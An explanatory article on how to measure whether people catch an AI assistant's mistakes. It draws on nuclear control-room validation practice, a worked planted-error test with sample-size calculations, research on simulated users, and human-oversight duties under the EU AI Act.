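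Researchers also introduce errors in very different ways. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one in which a chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz. In another, an AI playing a typical customer made up a reply to a question it had no data to answer. A 60% catch rate would therefore mean something different in each study.

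### How a regulator tests a control room

Nuclear engineers have a much stricter procedure, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review control-room designs. A company with a new design has to show that crews in a realistic simulator can run the plant safely. The NRC calls this integrated system validation because it tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together.

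The company chooses scenarios that cover normal running, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays. Some must require people to monitor an important automatic system. Others add fatigue or a sudden jump in workload, or are designed to provoke mistakes to see whether the crew recovers. The company should not favour scenarios that are easy to stage, resemble textbook accidents or are bound to go well. Each scenario has a script that sets the plant's starting state, when each failure occurs and when the scenario ends. The script also includes answers for the test staff who play people outside the control room, in case the crew phones them.

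The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design, though they may work for the same company. The crews should resemble the plant's future operators, which rules out designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their skill. Participants train until their performance levels off but don't rehearse the test scenarios.

The company also decides in advance which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic. Completing a vital task in time might be pass/fail, while a workload rating might help explain why a crew was late. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. The NRC expects a margin of error because performance may vary more in a real plant than in a test. It also notes that test crews may not face the conflict between safety and productivity that real crews do.

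### Three crews and twelve reactors

NuScale, an American reactor company, used this procedure to support its plan to have six licensed operators run 12 small reactors from one control room. According to *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies* (Tovar and Bowman, 2020), a presentation by two NuScale managers, existing rules would have required 30 operators per shift. The company hired test operators, gave them 56 lectures over nine weeks and put each crew through 36 simulator sessions over ten weeks. Three crews then took part in a validation with 12 full-scale scenarios.

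*Human Factors Engineering*, the NRC's review of the design, describes the 22 participants. Nine had held licences at commercial plants, eight had been unlicensed plant operators or had run naval reactors, and five were engineers who had never operated a plant. They completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and answered questions about the plant's state while experts observed them. The participants made several errors, none of which affected safety, and apparently no errors of commission.

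The NRC accepted the results but acknowledged that errors of commission were unlikely to appear in such a small sample. Even if all three crews had run all 12 scenarios, an error that occurs in one run in 50 would have had a 48% chance of never appearing in the 36 runs. Validation of this kind is good at revealing common problems, but it cannot show that rare ones are absent.

Researchers who test AI assistants can copy most of this procedure but should leave out the months of training. The NRC wants trained crews because trained crews will run the plant. By the same reasoning, a test of a chat assistant should use people with no more training than its ordinary users.

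### A small test of an AI assistant

In this invented example, a letting agency's staff use an assistant to answer tenants' questions about a 12-page lease. Each participant handles 20 questions, each with one right answer, such as how soon the agency must return a deposit. Half the participants, chosen at random, see a draft reply from the assistant and can send it or change it. The others have only the lease.

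Each person with the assistant gets 20 drafts, one of which contains a planted error, such as "30 days" where the lease says 14. The researchers vary which question has the error and when it appears, so that the result doesn't depend on one memorable mistake. They pair each person who has only the lease with someone who has the assistant, and compare their answers to the same question. The table shows possible results for 82 people in each group.

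| | With the assistant | Lease only |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the question with the planted error | 49 of 82 (60%) | 66 of 82 (80%) |
| Wrong on the other 19 questions | 78 of 1,558 (5%) | 249 of 1,558 (16%) |
| Right on all questions | 93% | 84% |

For staff who used the assistant, the first row shows the errors they caught and the second shows the correct drafts they rejected. The assistant made staff more accurate overall but less accurate on the questions it got wrong. The agency can combine the two scores with any assistant error rate to estimate overall accuracy. If the scores stayed the same as the error rate changed, staff would be more accurate with the assistant than without it unless it was wrong more than about three times in ten.

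*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used a similar comparison for court cases in which the defendant never responded. It counted reviewers as overreliant when they followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice.

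The agency should follow the NRC by having someone outside the assistant's design team write the planted errors, and by piloting the test on people who won't take part in the real one. It should also set a pass mark before running the test. For example, it might require staff using the assistant to catch errors at a rate no more than ten percentage points below that of staff working alone.

### How many people the test needs

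Suppose the true rates are 80% and 60%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is 81.1, so each group needs 82 people. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take nearly 300 people per group.

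The formula assumes 82 independent observations, and it is tempting to get them by giving 17 people five errors each. But someone who looks up every clause will probably catch all five, while someone who skims will miss most of them, so a person's second result adds less information than the first. If *m* is the number of errors per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results, then:

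people needed = 82 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

| Errors per person | People per group if results were independent | People per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 17 | 37 |
| 20 | 5 | 28 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the test would need at least 25 people, however many errors there are per person. The 0.3 is an assumption, although differences between drivers mattered about as much in Mole and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would have to estimate the actual correlation in a pilot.

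Testing the same people in both conditions can help, because each person's carefulness then affects both scores and makes them correlated. The agency could have everyone answer ten questions with the assistant and ten without. But people would learn the lease as they went, so half would have to start with the assistant and half without it.

A sample of 82 also limits how well the score repeats. If the true catch rate were 60% and the agency ran the same test twice with different people, the two results could easily differ by up to 15 points by chance. A fall from 60% to 50% after an update would therefore be weak evidence that the new version is harder to check.

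### Rare errors and suspicious participants

Tests require a lot of checking when errors are as rare as they are in ordinary use. The table shows how much one group must do to encounter 82 errors, at two minutes per draft.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Drafts to check | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 328 | 11 |
| 5% | 1,640 | 55 |
| 1% | 8,200 | 273 |

Researchers can save money by planting more errors, but people who find a mistake in every fourth draft will probably check the rest more carefully than they would at work. The result would then overstate how many errors they normally catch. One compromise is to test most people at the higher error rate and a smaller group at a realistic one, then estimate how much the higher rate raises the score.

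The NRC warns that participants may try to work out how their performance is expected to vary, supply the results they think the testers want, or try harder because someone is watching. Planting only one error per person avoids the worst of these effects. If researchers plant several, they should separately report how many people caught the first one, since anyone who finds it has reason to look for more.

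If an employer repeats the test every few months, staff will learn that some errors are deliberate. The score will then measure how well they check when they know errors may be planted. That is useful to an employer who intends to keep planting them, but the score can't be compared with one from an office that never has. The employer also needs a reliable way to stop the wrong replies from reaching tenants, and a large stock of errors, because staff will tell one another about them.

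### When the model changes

A new model may stop confusing 14 days with 30 and start misreading how two clauses fit together. The old planted errors would then no longer resemble its real mistakes. The agency could use two sets of drafts, one kept the same for years to show whether the staff have changed, and one containing mistakes the current model makes. If staff still catch 60% of the old errors but only 45% of the new ones, the new mistakes are probably harder to spot.

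Saved drafts are no use for testing conversations or agents, because these respond to what the user does. For these tests, researchers need the original model, which its maker may have withdrawn. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 because it had appeared in the original paper on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, but Anthropic had retired the model in October 2025.

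The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, expects a new validation test if a modification may change people's tasks, make them more demanding, or affect other controls and procedures in ways that worsen performance. Minor changes may not need one. On this basis, the agency testing the assistant could skip the test for a version that gives the same answers faster, but not for one that sends replies by itself. The NRC also wants companies to check whether habits from the old equipment cause mistakes with the new equipment, so the agency should test existing users as well as newcomers.

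### Simulated users

Researchers could save most of this cost by having language models play the participants. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea for reliance. It uses published results from Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The table shows how often people and two models relied on answers about college mathematics.

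| Wording of the answer | People | Qwen 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Moderately confident | 58.5% | 9.2% | 94.8% |
| Unsure | 14.6% | 0.0% | 83.3% |

With a second method, which used the models' probabilities for each choice, the best model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of people would have been off by about 3.5 points. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so current models might do better.

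However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic overall as simulated users. The study compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in τ-bench. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at the outset. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it more like a person, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

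Simulated customers also used less accusatory language than people and were more likely to change their approach politely. This matters for reliance because a test of whether users catch errors needs simulated users who object as often as people do. But the researchers counted certain words and phrases across whole conversations, so they could not tell whether a complaint was a response to a particular mistake.

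Results also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators. They then had people do 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%. Some of this gap may be chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the results of just five simulated runs. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator may misrepresent some users much more than others.

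Other studies suggest the same. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's text and judgements. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, randomly assigned 1,298 people to use a language model or another source of information in ten medical scenarios. People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions fail to predict such problems.

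For the letting agency, a simulated user would be a cheap way to find ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key before the real test. It could not supply the catch rate, because the agency needs to know whether a person on their eighteenth draft will bother to read the lease, and a model spotting "30 days" shows only that the model can read it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

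### What companies and public evaluators publish

AI companies have published some evidence of this kind, mostly as separate studies. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands comes closest to a benchmark, but it provides only one of the two scores, the errors caught.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reported people's fact-checking accuracy separately for questions the AI assistant got right and questions it got wrong. The model was not very confident on any of these questions. When people saw only the evidence the assistant had found, they answered 79.3% of the questions it got right correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On questions it got wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so seeing the evidence did no apparent harm. The forms of help that were most useful when the assistant was right were also the most harmful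 when it was wrong.

Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute have co-written research on reliance, including Shi and colleagues' work on AI oversight and the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, which also has an author from OpenAI. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of harm from overreliance on language models, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure it.

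Existing studies can disagree. Shi and colleagues found that people caught fewer errors when an assistant split questions into parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found no such pattern on 122 hard questions when people worked on the parts without seeing the model's answers. Differences in the tasks or the study designs could explain this, and only a shared test would show which. No company appears to publish a catch rate with each new model, so a buyer can compare two assistants' accuracy but not how well people notice the assistants' mistakes.

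### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require "high-risk" AI systems to allow effective human oversight. This category includes many systems used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse its advice.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match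 before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, as the trade association Leaseurope explains.

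Article 14 does not specify what share of errors users must catch or require a test with users. A provider of recruitment software could add a stop button and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether recruiters notice when the system wrongly rejects an applicant. Awareness of the bias may not be enough, since training about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka and colleagues' experiments. The provider could get much better evidence by planting a few wrongly rejected applications among correct decisions and counting how many the recruiters catch.
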